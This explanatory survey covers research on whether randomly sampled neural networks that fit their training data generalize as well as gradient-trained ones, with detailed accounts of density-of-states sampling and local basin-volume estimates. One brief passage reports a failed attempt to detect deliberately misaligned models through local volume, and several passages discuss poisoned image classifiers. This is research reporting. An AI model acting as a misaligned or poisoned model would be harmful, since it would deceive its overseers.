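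Chiang and colleagues divided by the product of the layer norms, which replaces L with an upper bound that can be far too high. L depends on how much each layer can stretch its input, which is called the layer's spectral norm. The L2 norm of a layer's weights is at least as large as its spectral norm, and the gap grows with the rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions in which it acts.

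Wider layers usually have a higher rank. In LeNet on MNIST, for example, the first fully connected layer has 20 units with 32 inputs each at one sixth of the full width. If its weights are random, a standard approximation for random matrices puts its L2 norm at about 2.5 times its spectral norm. At full width, the layer has 120 units with 256 inputs each, and the ratio is about 6.5. The other layers have their own ratios, and these all multiply together.

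A wide network therefore tends to need a larger true margin than a narrow one to get the same loss under this normalization. Wide networks may do better than narrow ones in the same bin simply because their training images lie farther from the boundary.

Peleg and Hein calculated both losses for LeNets of four widths. Within bins of the loss that Chiang and colleagues used, the accuracy of random interpolators rose with width, which confirms the original observation. Within bins of the Lipschitz normalized loss, it fell with width. Both analyses used the same networks and test accuracies and differed only in how the networks were sorted into bins.

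Wider random interpolators aren't necessarily worse overall, even though accuracy falls with width within the Lipschitz bins. They have slightly larger margins on average, so more of them land in the low-loss bins, where accuracy is higher, and this offsets the fall inside each bin. Some bins also contain no networks at certain widths. Because of these ambiguities, Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on average test accuracy and the acceptance probability, neither of which requires a normalized loss.

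### Wider networks

The width experiments shrink every layer of LeNet by the same proportion, but the smallest version cuts the fully connected layers further. These are some of the sizes for MNIST.

| Width | Filters in the convolutional layers | Units in the fully connected layers | Weights, including bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (fully connected layers 1/24) | 1 and 2 | 5, 3 and 2 | 269 |
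| 1/6 | 1 and 2 | 20, 14 and 2 | 1,062 |
| 2/6 | 2 and 5 | 40, 28 and 2 | 4,753 |
| 4/6 | 4 and 10 | 80, 56 and 2 | 18,644 |
| Full | 6 and 16 | 120, 84 and 2 | 43,746 |

Even the network with 269 weights is overparameterized, because it can fit any labelling of the 32 training digits. For each width and training-set size, Peleg and Hein generated 100 interpolating networks with each method and repeated this on four sets of training images.

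By Peleg and Hein's test, the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. SGD improved with width on all three architectures and both image collections, while guess-and-check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement for LeNet on CIFAR-10 up to a width of 2/6. The distribution of accuracies among random interpolators also matched between the narrowest and widest LeNets, so the average wasn't stable merely because very good and very bad networks both became more common.

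The acceptance probability also stayed about the same as the networks grew. A random LeNet with 43,746 weights fit the training digits about as often as one with 269. The acceptance probabilities already determine the expected accuracy, so this is a useful check on the sampling but not really separate evidence.

So width appears to make better networks available to SGD without making those networks more common. It also doesn't harm random interpolators, which is surprising because, under classical theory, having about 160 times as many weights should make overfitting worse. The result may not hold for every kind of network, as Pakman and colleagues found that width did improve random sampling when the weights were binary.

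Peleg and Hein also trained the narrowest network on 400 images. It could still fit them perfectly, and it generalized much better than after training on a few dozen. So even this network has weights that fit the smaller set and generalize well, but SGD doesn't find them from the smaller set alone. Peleg and Hein ask whether a better optimizer could. If so, the trend towards ever larger networks would partly reflect a shortcoming of current optimizers.

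### Deeper networks

To vary depth, Peleg and Hein started with the LeNet at width 2/6 and repeatedly removed its largest layer. On MNIST, this reduced the network from five layers and 4,753 weights to one convolutional and one fully connected layer with 198 weights. They also varied the depth of the MLP and the ResNet.

Guess-and-check consistently did worse as the networks got deeper. SGD's results varied. With LeNet, its accuracy stayed about the same when separating the digits 0 and 7, but fell on harder tasks such as 3 and 5 or the CIFAR-10 pairs. With both methods, the images also lay closer to the decision boundary in deeper networks. SGD did not benefit from depth in any of the tests.

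The acceptance probability also fell with depth, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that deep random networks produce more complex functions. The number of weights alone can't explain the drop, because widening LeNet multiplied the number of weights by about 160 without changing the acceptance probability, while deepening it multiplied the number by only 24 and greatly reduced the acceptance probability.

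Because the harm from depth appears even without an optimizer, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture. This explanation fits the harder tasks, where both methods get worse together. It fits 0 and 7 less well, because the accuracy of random interpolators falls with depth while SGD's holds steady, so the optimizer's contribution must be growing. Peleg and Hein acknowledge that SGD can compensate for the extra complexity on easy problems. They also limit the finding to small training sets and don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

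### The check with 128 images

To see whether these trends depend on having so few examples, Peleg and Hein repeated the width and depth experiments on the digits 0 and 7 with 128 training images. Increasing width still helped SGD and left guess-and-check unchanged, while increasing depth still hurt guess-and-check and had little effect on SGD.

Guess-and-check could get that far only because 0 and 7 are easy to tell apart. If random interpolators label each additional image correctly 95 percent of the time, going from 32 images to 128 takes about 140 times as many draws. At 70 percent, it takes more than 700 trillion times as many. Direct sampling is therefore least able to reach larger training sets on harder tasks, where knowing whether SGD keeps its advantage would be most useful. Pakman and colleagues, who estimated the volumes indirectly, found that the advantage generally shrinks as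 the training set grows from 30 to 600 examples.

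## Estimates for larger training sets from density-of-states sampling

Direct guess-and-check cannot extend the comparison to training sets of ordinary size. Pakman and colleagues estimate that, for a small network sorting digits into all ten classes, random interpolators of 300 images are right 66.6 percent of the time and random interpolators of 600 images 75.0 percent. Take 71 percent as the average in between. By the identity linking the number of guesses to accuracy, the additional 300 images multiply the average number of guesses by

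(1 / 0.71)^300 ≈ 10^45

Even 30 images are too many to fit by guessing weights at random. If random interpolators got each label right 28.5 percent of the time, their estimated accuracy at 30 images, fitting all 30 would take about 2 × 10^16 guesses. The real number is probably higher, since accuracy is lower with fewer images to fit.

Physicists often need to know the volume of states this rare. They estimate it by moving towards the states in small random steps and tracking how much rarer the states become along the way, instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance. Two research groups have applied this idea to the volume hypothesis. One found that typical networks with a low training loss generalize better than those trained with SGD. The other found that gradient-trained networks generalized better in every case, though the gap in percentage points shrank as the training set grew.

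### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The quantity to estimate is the density of states. In physics, this is the number of arrangements of a system's particles that have a given energy. For a neural network, weight settings take the place of arrangements and accuracy takes the place of energy. Let g(A, Q) be the volume of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The part with A = 100 percent describes what guess-and-check would find, because the probability that a random interpolator has test accuracy Q is

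g(100%, Q) / (sum of g(100%, Q′) over all test accuracies Q′)

*An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) introduced a way to estimate such densities. The method applies to networks as follows.

1. Divide the possible values of A and Q into cells. Set the estimate g to 1 in every cell and the update factor f to e, about 2.718. Start a histogram that counts visits to each cell.
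2. Propose a small random change to the current network, such as flipping the signs of a few weights, and measure the accuracies of the changed network.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old) / g(new)). Otherwise keep the current network.
4. Multiply the estimate for the cell that now holds the network by f, and add one visit to its count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the histogram is flat. Wang and Landau count it as flat when every cell has at least 80 percent of the average number of visits.
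6. Replace f with its square root, clear the histogram and return to step 2. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

The acceptance rule favours cells with low estimates, so the walk keeps moving away from common networks towards rare ones. With a fixed estimate g, it would visit each cell in proportion to V/g, where V is the cell's true volume. If it visits all cells equally often, g must be proportional to V.

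Suppose one cell holds 1,000 times as many networks as its neighbour. A random change is then 1,000 times less likely to lead from the large cell to the small one than from the small one to the large one. Once the estimate is right, the algorithm accepts every proposed move into the small cell but only one in 1,000 back into the large one, so the walk spends equal time in both.

The walk depends on an estimate that keeps changing, which causes errors. A large f gets the walk through all the cells quickly but leaves a rough estimate, which later rounds refine with smaller corrections. Wang and Landau stopped at f = exp(10^−8), which they reached by taking the square root of f 27 times. They tested the method on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. On a 32 by 32 grid, where the exact answer is known, their estimates of log g were off by 0.035 percent on average.

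The test labels help steer the walk. This would be cheating if the aim were to train a network, but it does no harm here because the final estimate corrects for the steering.

### Several walkers at once

A single walker may take impractically long to cross a wide range of values, or get stuck in one part of it. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, divided the range into overlapping windows and gave each window its own walkers. From time to time, two walkers in neighbouring windows try to swap their current states. If walker i holds state X and walker j holds state Y, and both states lie in the overlap, they swap with probability

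min(1, [g_i(X) / g_i(Y)] × [g_j(Y) / g_j(X)])

where g_i and g_j are the walkers' separate estimates. This is the usual acceptance rule applied to both moves at once. A state can then travel through all the windows, so it has a way out of a region where a single walker might have stayed trapped. In one protein model, a lone walker had not finished after a year of processor time, while every parallel run finished within a month. In a simulation of lipid molecules, the method recovered a density that varied by more than 1,600 orders of magnitude.

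Testing the volume hypothesis requires a density over two quantities, training accuracy and test accuracy. Valentim, Rocha and colleagues (2015) had already extended the parallel method to two quantities, the energy and magnetization of the Ising model, in *Exploring Replica-Exchange Wang-Landau sampling in higher-dimensional parameter space*. An earlier parallel scheme without swaps produced jumps where the separate pieces of the density met, and swapping appeared to remove them.

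*Density of states in neural networks* (2024) applies Wang-Landau sampling to neural networks but counts weight settings by training error only. Pakman and colleagues object that such a density gives no insight into generalization, which is true for a single training set. But the share of networks with zero training error is the acceptance probability, so comparing this share for n and n + 1 training examples would in principle give the average test accuracy. The estimates would have to be very precise, because one more example changes the logarithm of the probability by less than 1, while the logarithm can have a magnitude in the hundreds.

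### A first result on 40 points

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used the algorithm to compare typical networks with trained ones. Entropy here means the logarithm of volume, and a network in equilibrium is one drawn in proportion to volume from those with a given training loss. The networks had to tell apart two intertwined spiral arms in a plane, with 20 training points per arm. They had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons. Zhang limited each weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of neurons in a layer.

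Zhang also trained 100 networks of each kind with Adam, a gradient method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The trained networks averaged 71 to 78 percent accuracy on new points, depending on their size and the length of training. Equilibrium networks with the same training loss averaged 83 to 87 percent. They were 9 to 12 percentage points more accurate in all eight comparisons.

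Random sampling beat gradient training here with only 40 examples, close to the 32 images at which Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD, but the two studies select their networks differently. Guess-and-check accepts any network that fits the data, however small its margins, while Zhang's comparison considers only networks with a particular low training loss. With weights confined to a box, a network cannot keep lowering its loss by growing its weights, so a very low loss requires fairly large margins for the size of the weights. Zhang mentions no such box for the networks trained with Adam. If their weights could grow freely, they could reach the same loss with smaller normalized margins, and the comparison would favour the equilibrium networks.

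### Networks treated as molecular systems

Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to larger networks and more realistic data in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), which *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in April 2026. The study covers arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling.

Flipping or nudging weights at random is slow in larger networks, so Yang and colleagues used molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating how atoms move. They treated each weight as the coordinate of an atom and the training loss as the system's potential energy. The simulated atoms have momentum and respond to forces, so they can travel much farther than they would in a random walk of the same duration.

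The force comes from the gradient of the loss, which might seem to defeat the purpose of a test without gradient training. A simplified version with the loss as the only measured quantity shows why it doesn't. Let S(L) be the logarithm of the volume of networks with loss L. To visit all losses equally often, the simulation must visit a weight setting w with probability proportional to exp(−S(L(w))). The corresponding force on the weights is

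−(dS/dL) × ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Networks with higher losses usually have more volume, so dS/dL is positive and the force pushes towards lower losses. Its strength is just enough to offset their smaller volume. Among networks with exactly the same loss, the target distribution has no preference, so those with good test accuracy appear as often as their volume warrants. SGD has no such correction. It uses the gradient to reach a low loss, and whichever network it reaches is the result.

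Yang and colleagues estimated the volume of weight space as a function of training loss and test performance, then looked at where most of the volume lay at low training loss. They found that high-entropy networks, those in the regions with the most volume, generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD or similar methods. They call this the high-entropy advantage and attribute it to the larger share of weight space that networks that generalize occupy at low training loss, compared with those that don't. Pakman and colleagues describe the SGD baseline as highly optimized and report that, on many of the tasks, volume peaked at performance similar to or better than SGD's.

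The high-entropy advantage reverses the order that Peleg and Hein found and conflicts with the later results of Pakman and colleagues. With 300 MNIST images, for example, their smallest network reached 83.2 percent accuracy with gradient descent and 66.6 percent with random sampling.

Yang and colleagues found that the high-entropy advantage was more pronounced in narrow networks, and in one of their examples it disappeared once the networks were wide enough. Practitioners usually prefer wide networks, so the advantage may be weakest in the networks that people most want to explain. In narrow networks, it still suggests that SGD misses good solutions that take up a large volume of weight space.

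Later work used the same approach to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly and then, much later, suddenly starts to generalize. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the delay to the behaviour of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly freezes into a disordered state and takes a very long time to settle into a more stable one. On this account, gradient-based optimizers have an implicit bias that makes generalization worse, because they lower the loss so fast that the network gets trapped among solutions that fit the training data but don't generalize.

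*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that already generalize perfectly on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. After memorizing new, noisy data, networks sampled by entropy kept about 95 percent test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75 percent. Networks with the same test accuracy can therefore differ in how easily further training damages them.

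### Training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images

Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets, while Yang and colleagues had used larger ones. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the disagreement and used the parallel Wang-Landau method to test sizes in between.

The networks are binary, so each weight is either +1 or −1. This makes a network resemble the Ising model, with weights in place of magnets. It also makes the volume of a set of networks easy to define, as the number of networks in the set. The base model has one convolutional layer with six filters, a fully connected layer of 64 units and an output layer for ten classes, with 75,958 weights in total. A deeper model has a second convolutional layer, which adds only 324 weights. A wider model doubles the fully connected layer to 128 units and has 151,862 weights.

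The data were MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of clothing in ten classes. Every training set had equal numbers of examples from all ten classes.

Each proposed change flipped three to nine weights, and at that size the sampler accepted about 40 percent of proposals. After every proposal, the program measured accuracy on the full training set and all 10,000 test images. Each walker ran on its own graphics processor and made about 1.5 million proposals an hour. With four or six walkers in parallel, the runs for 300 and 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours (almost 27 days).

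Each walker made fewer than a billion proposals, while the base model has 2^75,958 possible weight settings. The method can work with such a tiny sample because it compares the volumes of only neighbouring cells and combines these comparisons to estimate larger differences in volume.

To limit computation, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and, for each case, test accuracies within a 10-point range. They chose the range by trial and error to include the largest volume. For example, for the base model on 300 MNIST images, the first of four walkers covered test accuracies from 62.0 to 65.9 percent, the next 64.0 to 67.9 percent, and so on. Because these runs leave out most of the density of states, they give the relative volumes of interpolating networks with different test accuracies but not the acceptance probability.

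In every case, volume peaked at one test accuracy and fell rapidly on both sides. Nearly all random interpolators would therefore have a test accuracy close to the peak, and Pakman and colleagues use the peak's accuracy as the accuracy of random sampling. The base model on MNIST gave these results.

| Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD | Gap to gradient descent |
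|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 13.5 points |

Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set for each step, whereas SGD here used batches of 5, 30 or 60 images. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10 percent of the time, so with 30 training images random sampling covers 38 percent of the gap in accuracy between chance and gradient descent, and with 600 it covers 83 percent.

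### Why the peak moves and narrows

An approximation used in the early work on exhaustive learning helps explain these curves. Let V(Q) be the volume of all networks with accuracy Q on new images, whether or not they fit the training set. Such a network fits D independent training images with probability Q^D, so the expected volume of interpolating networks with accuracy Q is V(Q) × Q^D. Its logarithm is

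log V(Q) + D × log Q

The first term falls as Q rises because more accurate networks are rarer, while the second rises because they are more likely to fit the training set. At the peak the two slopes cancel, so log V(Q) falls at a rate of D/Q.

For the base model on MNIST, this implies that with 300 images, where accuracy is 66.6 percent, networks become about 90 times rarer with each further percentage point of accuracy. With 600 images, where accuracy is 75 percent, they become about 3,000 times rarer. More data favours accurate networks more strongly, but the volume of such networks also shrinks much faster as accuracy rises, so doubling the training set raised the accuracy of random interpolators by only about eight points.

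Pakman and colleagues also found that the peaks became sharper as the training set grew, for every architecture and both datasets. They interpret this as volume concentrating around a narrow range of accuracies. The approximation suggests that part of the sharpening would happen with any architecture, because the second term adds a curvature of D/Q², which rises from about 680 at 300 images to about 1,070 at 600. A sharper peak means only that random interpolators become more alike in accuracy, and that accuracy could still be mediocre.

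### Does the optimizer's advantage shrink?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Their conference abstract omits the word "generally", but the conclusion matches their results only with that qualifier. How well the results support the conclusion also depends on how one measures the advantage.

In percentage points, the advantage is smaller with 600 images than with 30 in all six combinations of model and dataset, for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. However, 4 of the 12 gaps widen between 300 and 600 images. For the deeper model on MNIST, the gap to gradient descent grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points, and the gap to SGD from 6.5 to 7.1. The gap to SGD also grows slightly for the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST. Most of these increases are around one point, well within the variation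 between training runs, so they are weak evidence of a reversal.

A gap in percentage points has a more basic weakness. It must shrink to zero as two methods approach perfect accuracy, even if one always makes ten times as many mistakes as the other. The ratio of their error rates doesn't have this problem. For the base model on MNIST with 30 training images, random interpolators mislabel 71.5 percent of test images and gradient descent mislabels 41.3 percent, a ratio of 1.73. With 600 training images, the error rates are 25.0 and 11.5 percent, and the ratio rises to 2.17.

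The next table gives the gap to gradient descent and the error ratios for all six combinations.

| Dataset and model | Gap to gradient descent at 30, 300 and 600 images | Error ratio to gradient descent, 30 to 600 images | Error ratio to SGD, 30 to 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 1.73 to 2.17 | 1.62 to 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 1.57 to 1.87 | 1.31 to 1.36 |
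| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 1.71 to 2.08 | 1.65 to 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 1.66 to 1.39 | 1.56 to 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 1.46 to 1.19 | 1.35 to 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 1.72 to 1.56 | 1.62 to 1.58 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls in all six comparisons, which supports Pakman and colleagues. On MNIST, it rises in five of the six. The exception is the base model against SGD. Random sampling seems to have gained on SGD there because SGD did worse relative to full-batch gradient descent, scoring 2.8 points below it with 30 images and 6.8 points below it with 600.

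The pattern was similar on Fashion-MNIST. Between 30 and 300 images, the ratio of the sampled networks' error to gradient descent's barely changed for any of the three models. Most of the drop in the ratio came between 300 and 600 images, when gradient descent improved little or not at all. Its accuracy went from 76.5 to 76.4 percent for the base model and from 72.8 to 71.0 percent for the deeper one. Doubling the training images should help, and the results at 600 images varied by several points between runs, so at least some of the narrowing probably reflects poor training by gradient descent.

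For every model and both datasets, random interpolators of 600 images did worse than networks trained on 300 images with either gradient method. Random sampling therefore needs more than twice as much data to match gradient training on 300 images. It needs less than ten times as much to match gradient training on 30 images, because random interpolators of 300 images always did better than networks trained on 30.

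I think these results establish a narrower conclusion than Pakman and colleagues draw. Random sampling gets much better with more data and closes most of the gap between chance and gradient training. It is still unclear whether the optimizer's bias becomes less important, since on MNIST gradient descent avoids a growing share of the mistakes that random interpolators make.

### Limits of the binary experiments

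Binary weights make the volumes countable, but they make gradient training awkward because a weight that can only be +1 or −1 cannot move slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Pakman and colleagues therefore trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps a hidden real number for each weight. The network computes its outputs using only the signs of these numbers. The optimizer makes small changes to the numbers, and a weight flips when its number crosses zero.

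The comparison is therefore between random sampling and this workaround, which Pakman and colleagues used with Adam at a single learning rate. SGD had lower average accuracy than full-batch gradient descent in 16 of the 18 combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. For the deeper model on 30 MNIST images, its accuracy was 46.2 percent, plus or minus 10.1 points. A better method for training binary networks could widen the gaps, and they might then no longer shrink with more data. Peleg and Hein's result with standard initialization shows how much a comparison can change when SGD runs under better conditions.

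Networks with continuous weights might also behave differently under random sampling. In a continuous network, SGD can keep increasing the margins through small weight changes after it has fitted the data. Binary networks allow less of this, so results from them could understate how useful the optimizer normally is. Pakman and colleagues say that they don't aim to model modern large-scale training directly.

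Restricting the walkers to part of the density of states may also keep them from reaching some networks. Vogel and colleagues warn that very narrow windows can lock a walker out of some states, because every path to them passes through values outside the window. Networks with at most five training errors might likewise form separate pockets that a walker could only reach by passing through networks with more errors. The estimates would then describe only the pockets that the walkers happened to enter. Pakman and colleagues ran the estimate four times for the deeper model on 30 MNIST images to show how much it varies, but isolated pockets would be more of a concern in the longer runs with 300 and 600 images.

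Their largest training sets have 600 images, 1 percent of the 60,000 in the full MNIST training set. Extending the trend to the full set would be speculative, especially because the gap in points and the error ratio already move in opposite directions on MNIST.

### Whether training-set size resolves the disagreement

Other evidence supports the idea that more data helps typical solutions. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) measured the volumes of different minima (low points of the loss landscape) while varying the amount of training data. They found some minima that generalize well but occupy so little volume that training is unlikely to find them. As the training set grows, these minima become larger relative to the others. This fits with random sampling, where each new example eliminates networks that get it wrong.

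Training-set size still does not fully explain the conflicting results. Gradient training beat random sampling by at least 5.4 points in every case that Pakman and colleagues tested, whereas Yang and colleagues often found sampling ahead. On one measure the trend is towards Yang and colleagues' result, but it stops well short of it. Zhang's spiral experiment is also hard to explain by training-set size, because sampling won there with only 40 training points. But 40 points may give more information about a curve in a plane than 40 photographs give about birds and ships, so the number of examples may have to be judged against the difficulty of the task.

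The difference in acceptance rules is at least as plausible an explanation. Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, compare gradient training with all networks that fit the data, and in both studies gradient training generalizes better. Zhang and Yang and colleagues compare it with networks that have a low training loss, and there sampling often generalizes better. Requiring a low loss discards most random interpolators, namely those with small margins, which tend to generalize worst. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the task and the continuous-weight network fixed, vary the number of training examples, and apply both acceptance rules at each training set size.

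## Measuring the volume around a single trained network

Density-of-states sampling took weeks of computation for a network with 76,000 weights. Researchers can estimate volume with much less computation by starting from a trained network. They move away from its weights in random directions, record how far they can go before its loss or behaviour changes noticeably, and calculate the volume of the surrounding region from these distances. This only requires running the network many times with altered weights, so the method works on models with millions of weights. But it measures one region at a time, while guess-and-check samples from all regions.

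### From distances to volumes

Huang, Emam and colleagues used this method in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. They defined a trained network's basin as the nearby weight settings with a training loss below 0.1. Let r(u) be the distance from the trained weights to the edge of the basin in direction u. For a network with n weights, the volume of the basin is

V = ω_n × (average of r(u)^n over all directions u)

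where ω_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. They estimated the average from 3,000 random directions.

One test used SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. An ordinary network reached 97.1 percent test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2 percent, though both fit the training set perfectly. The basins around good networks had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones. A small difference in width can produce this ratio because the space has so many dimensions. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of the one trained on CIFAR-10, a basin 9 percent wider in every direction has 10^10,000 times the volume.

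In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI changed both the region and the measure of volume. Their region contains networks that make nearly the same predictions as the trained one, whether or not those predictions are right. They measure the difference in predictions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two networks agree on the probability of every answer and grows as their probabilities differ more.

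Scherlis and Belrose also measure volume using the Gaussian distribution from which the weights are initialized, because ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, some pixels in their digit images are never used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the predictions. The volume under the Gaussian is the acceptance probability of a guess-and-check that accepts only near-copies of one particular network.

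The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a trained network and a cutoff, usually an average KL divergence of 0.01.
2. Draw a random direction in weight space.
3. Search for the distance at which the divergence reaches the cutoff.
4. Add up the Gaussian probability along the line to that point, multiplying by r^(n−1) at distance r because a region spreads out as it gets farther from its centre.
5. Repeat for 100 or more directions and average the results.

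The method counts only weight settings that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region. If the region curves, the method leaves out the part around the bend.

### Why random directions underestimate the volume

A more serious problem is that a few rare directions can account for nearly all the volume. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is 10^500 times that of a ball of radius 1. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit how far it can go. The distance r satisfies

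1/r² ≈ average of 1/R² over the axes = (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505

where R is the radius along an axis. So r is about 1.41, and r^1000 is about 10^148. A typical direction therefore gives a volume 352 orders of magnitude too small.

The average over all directions would still be correct, but it depends on directions so close to the long axes that no practical sample includes one. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^m or more is at most 1 in 10^m, so Scherlis and Belrose treat the result as a lower bound.

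Comparing lower bounds can rank two volumes in the wrong order. A ball of radius 1.5 in the same 1,000 dimensions would have a measured volume of about 10^176, so it would appear far larger than the ellipsoid even though it is actually 10^324 times smaller.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by importance sampling, which means drawing more often the directions likely to contribute most to the volume, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1 to get v = Pu, measure the distance r along v, and use r^n / |v|^n in place of r^n. In the ellipsoid example, every direction would give exactly 10^500 if P stretched the long axes by √10 and shrank the short ones by the same factor.

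Nobody knows the shape of a real network's region in advance, so Scherlis and Belrose construct P from the Adam optimizer's running average of each weight's squared gradient. A small average suggests that the loss is fairly flat along that weight. They can compare choices of P by seeing which gives the largest volume. On their smallest network, Adam's averages worked about as well as calculating the curvature along each weight. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures barely improved on random directions. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their best estimates come to the true volume.

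### Volumes of trained and poisoned networks

The tested networks were one with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits, a version of the ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and the small language model Pythia 31M. The estimated chance of drawing Pythia 31M at random, to within the usual cutoff, was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

A chance of 1 in 2^b corresponds to b bits of information, so Pythia's figure comes to about 39 bits per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. This suggests that the estimated chance is still far too low, or that the Gaussian prior gives very little probability to weights as large as those training produces.

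Pythia's volume dropped sharply at the start of training, then fell smoothly and roughly exponentially. Scherlis and Belrose expected a decline, because the more a network learns, the harder its behaviour is to match by chance. A large volume by itself therefore doesn't show that a network is good, and comparing volumes makes sense only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

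Scherlis and Belrose found that a poisoned ConvNeXt had a smaller volume than an ordinary one by the end of training, even when they measured volume on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation images and the poisoned images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose think the poisoning at first only slowed learning, which also slowed the fall in volume.

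Later tests of the method were less encouraging. EleutherAI trained networks on modular addition and found that some with similar volumes learned quite differently, and that more of one type than another generalized. In another follow-up, it tried to use local volume to detect deliberately misaligned models and anomalous data, but other techniques did better. The group said it had no plans to continue this line of research.

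### Networks trained on more data

Poisoning produces networks that generalize unusually badly. Fan and colleagues added a comparison with networks that generalize unusually well for the amount of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could in principle find the same network, but in practice it never does. Networks trained on 60 images reached 67.5 percent test accuracy, and those trained on the full set reached 97.7 percent.

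Fan and colleagues measured the volume around both kinds of network using only the loss on the small training set. They counted weight settings with a loss below 0.1 and used 500 random directions scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. The networks trained on the small set consistently had the larger volumes, even though they generalized much worse. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

This seems to contradict the results for poisoned networks, where better generalization went with larger volume. But in both experiments the smaller region belongs to the network that had to fit additional examples. Fan and colleagues also found that mislabelled examples reduce the volume much more than the same number of correct ones. Adding mislabelled images equal to about 3 percent of the training set was enough to make a noticeable difference. So we can't tell from a small volume alone whether a network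 has learned more about the task or memorized errors.

Almost every region shrinks as the training set grows. Regions shrink fastest around networks that were not trained on the added images, and many of these regions disappear because the network's loss rises above the threshold. Fan and colleagues conclude that more data helps by removing the large regions of poorly generalizing networks that gradient descent would otherwise find.

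In the image-task experiments, the volume around networks trained on D examples followed an approximate power law. The longest distance among the sampled directions was proportional to D^α, with α about −0.18 for the main MNIST network. Ten times as much data therefore shortens this distance by about a third. Because the network has about 235,000 weights, the same increase in data reduces the estimated volume around it by about 43,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends on the loss threshold, and is −0.26 when the threshold is 0.01.

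The pattern did not hold on a spiral classification task or on modular arithmetic. With enough data, the trained networks sometimes had smaller volumes than networks trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small regions, which together occupy more volume than the large ones. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute with this method, because training that finds the largest region counts as support, while training that finds a smaller one can be explained by supposing there are many others like it.

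Pakman and colleagues point out that both of these studies define the volume hypothesis differently than they do. Fan and colleagues use the term to mean that gradient descent favours large regions of low training loss. Their MNIST results support that claim. But at face value, at least with 60 training images, the same results count against the claim that networks which generalize well occupy most of the volume. Fan and colleagues also cite Peleg and Hein as confirming that guessed and trained networks generalize similarly, although Peleg and Hein found a large gap under standard initialization.

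### One region and the total volume

The probability that guess-and-check returns a good network depends on the total volume of all good regions relative to that of all poor ones. In the following invented example, a good region has 1,000 times the volume of a poor one.

| Kind of region | Volume of one region | Number of regions | Total volume | Share of random interpolators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
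| Good | 10^−12 | 1 | 10^−12 | 0.1% |
| Poor | 10^−15 | 1,000,000 | 10^−9 | 99.9% |

Guess-and-check would return a poor network 999 times out of 1,000, even though a researcher who measured one region of each kind would conclude that volume strongly favours good networks. Swapping the labels in the table shows how good networks could dominate even though each good region is small, as in the results of Fan and colleagues.

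Poor regions could be numerous enough to make up for a factor of 10^10,000, like the one that Huang and colleagues measured, because there are 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 test images with ten classes, and nearly all of them are poor. Nobody knows how many of these labellings have a region of appreciable volume. Measuring one region would not answer this, even if the measurement were exact rather than a lower bound. Density-of-states estimates avoid the problem because they count all regions together.

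Poisoned networks are also much worse than typical random interpolators. Neither study measured the regions around the mediocre networks that guess-and-check returns, which would be needed to explain why it returns them.

Nor would total volumes alone predict what gradient descent finds. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds that training ends in region A rather than region B into two factors:

P(A) / P(B) = [V(A) / V(B)] × [d(A) / d(B)]

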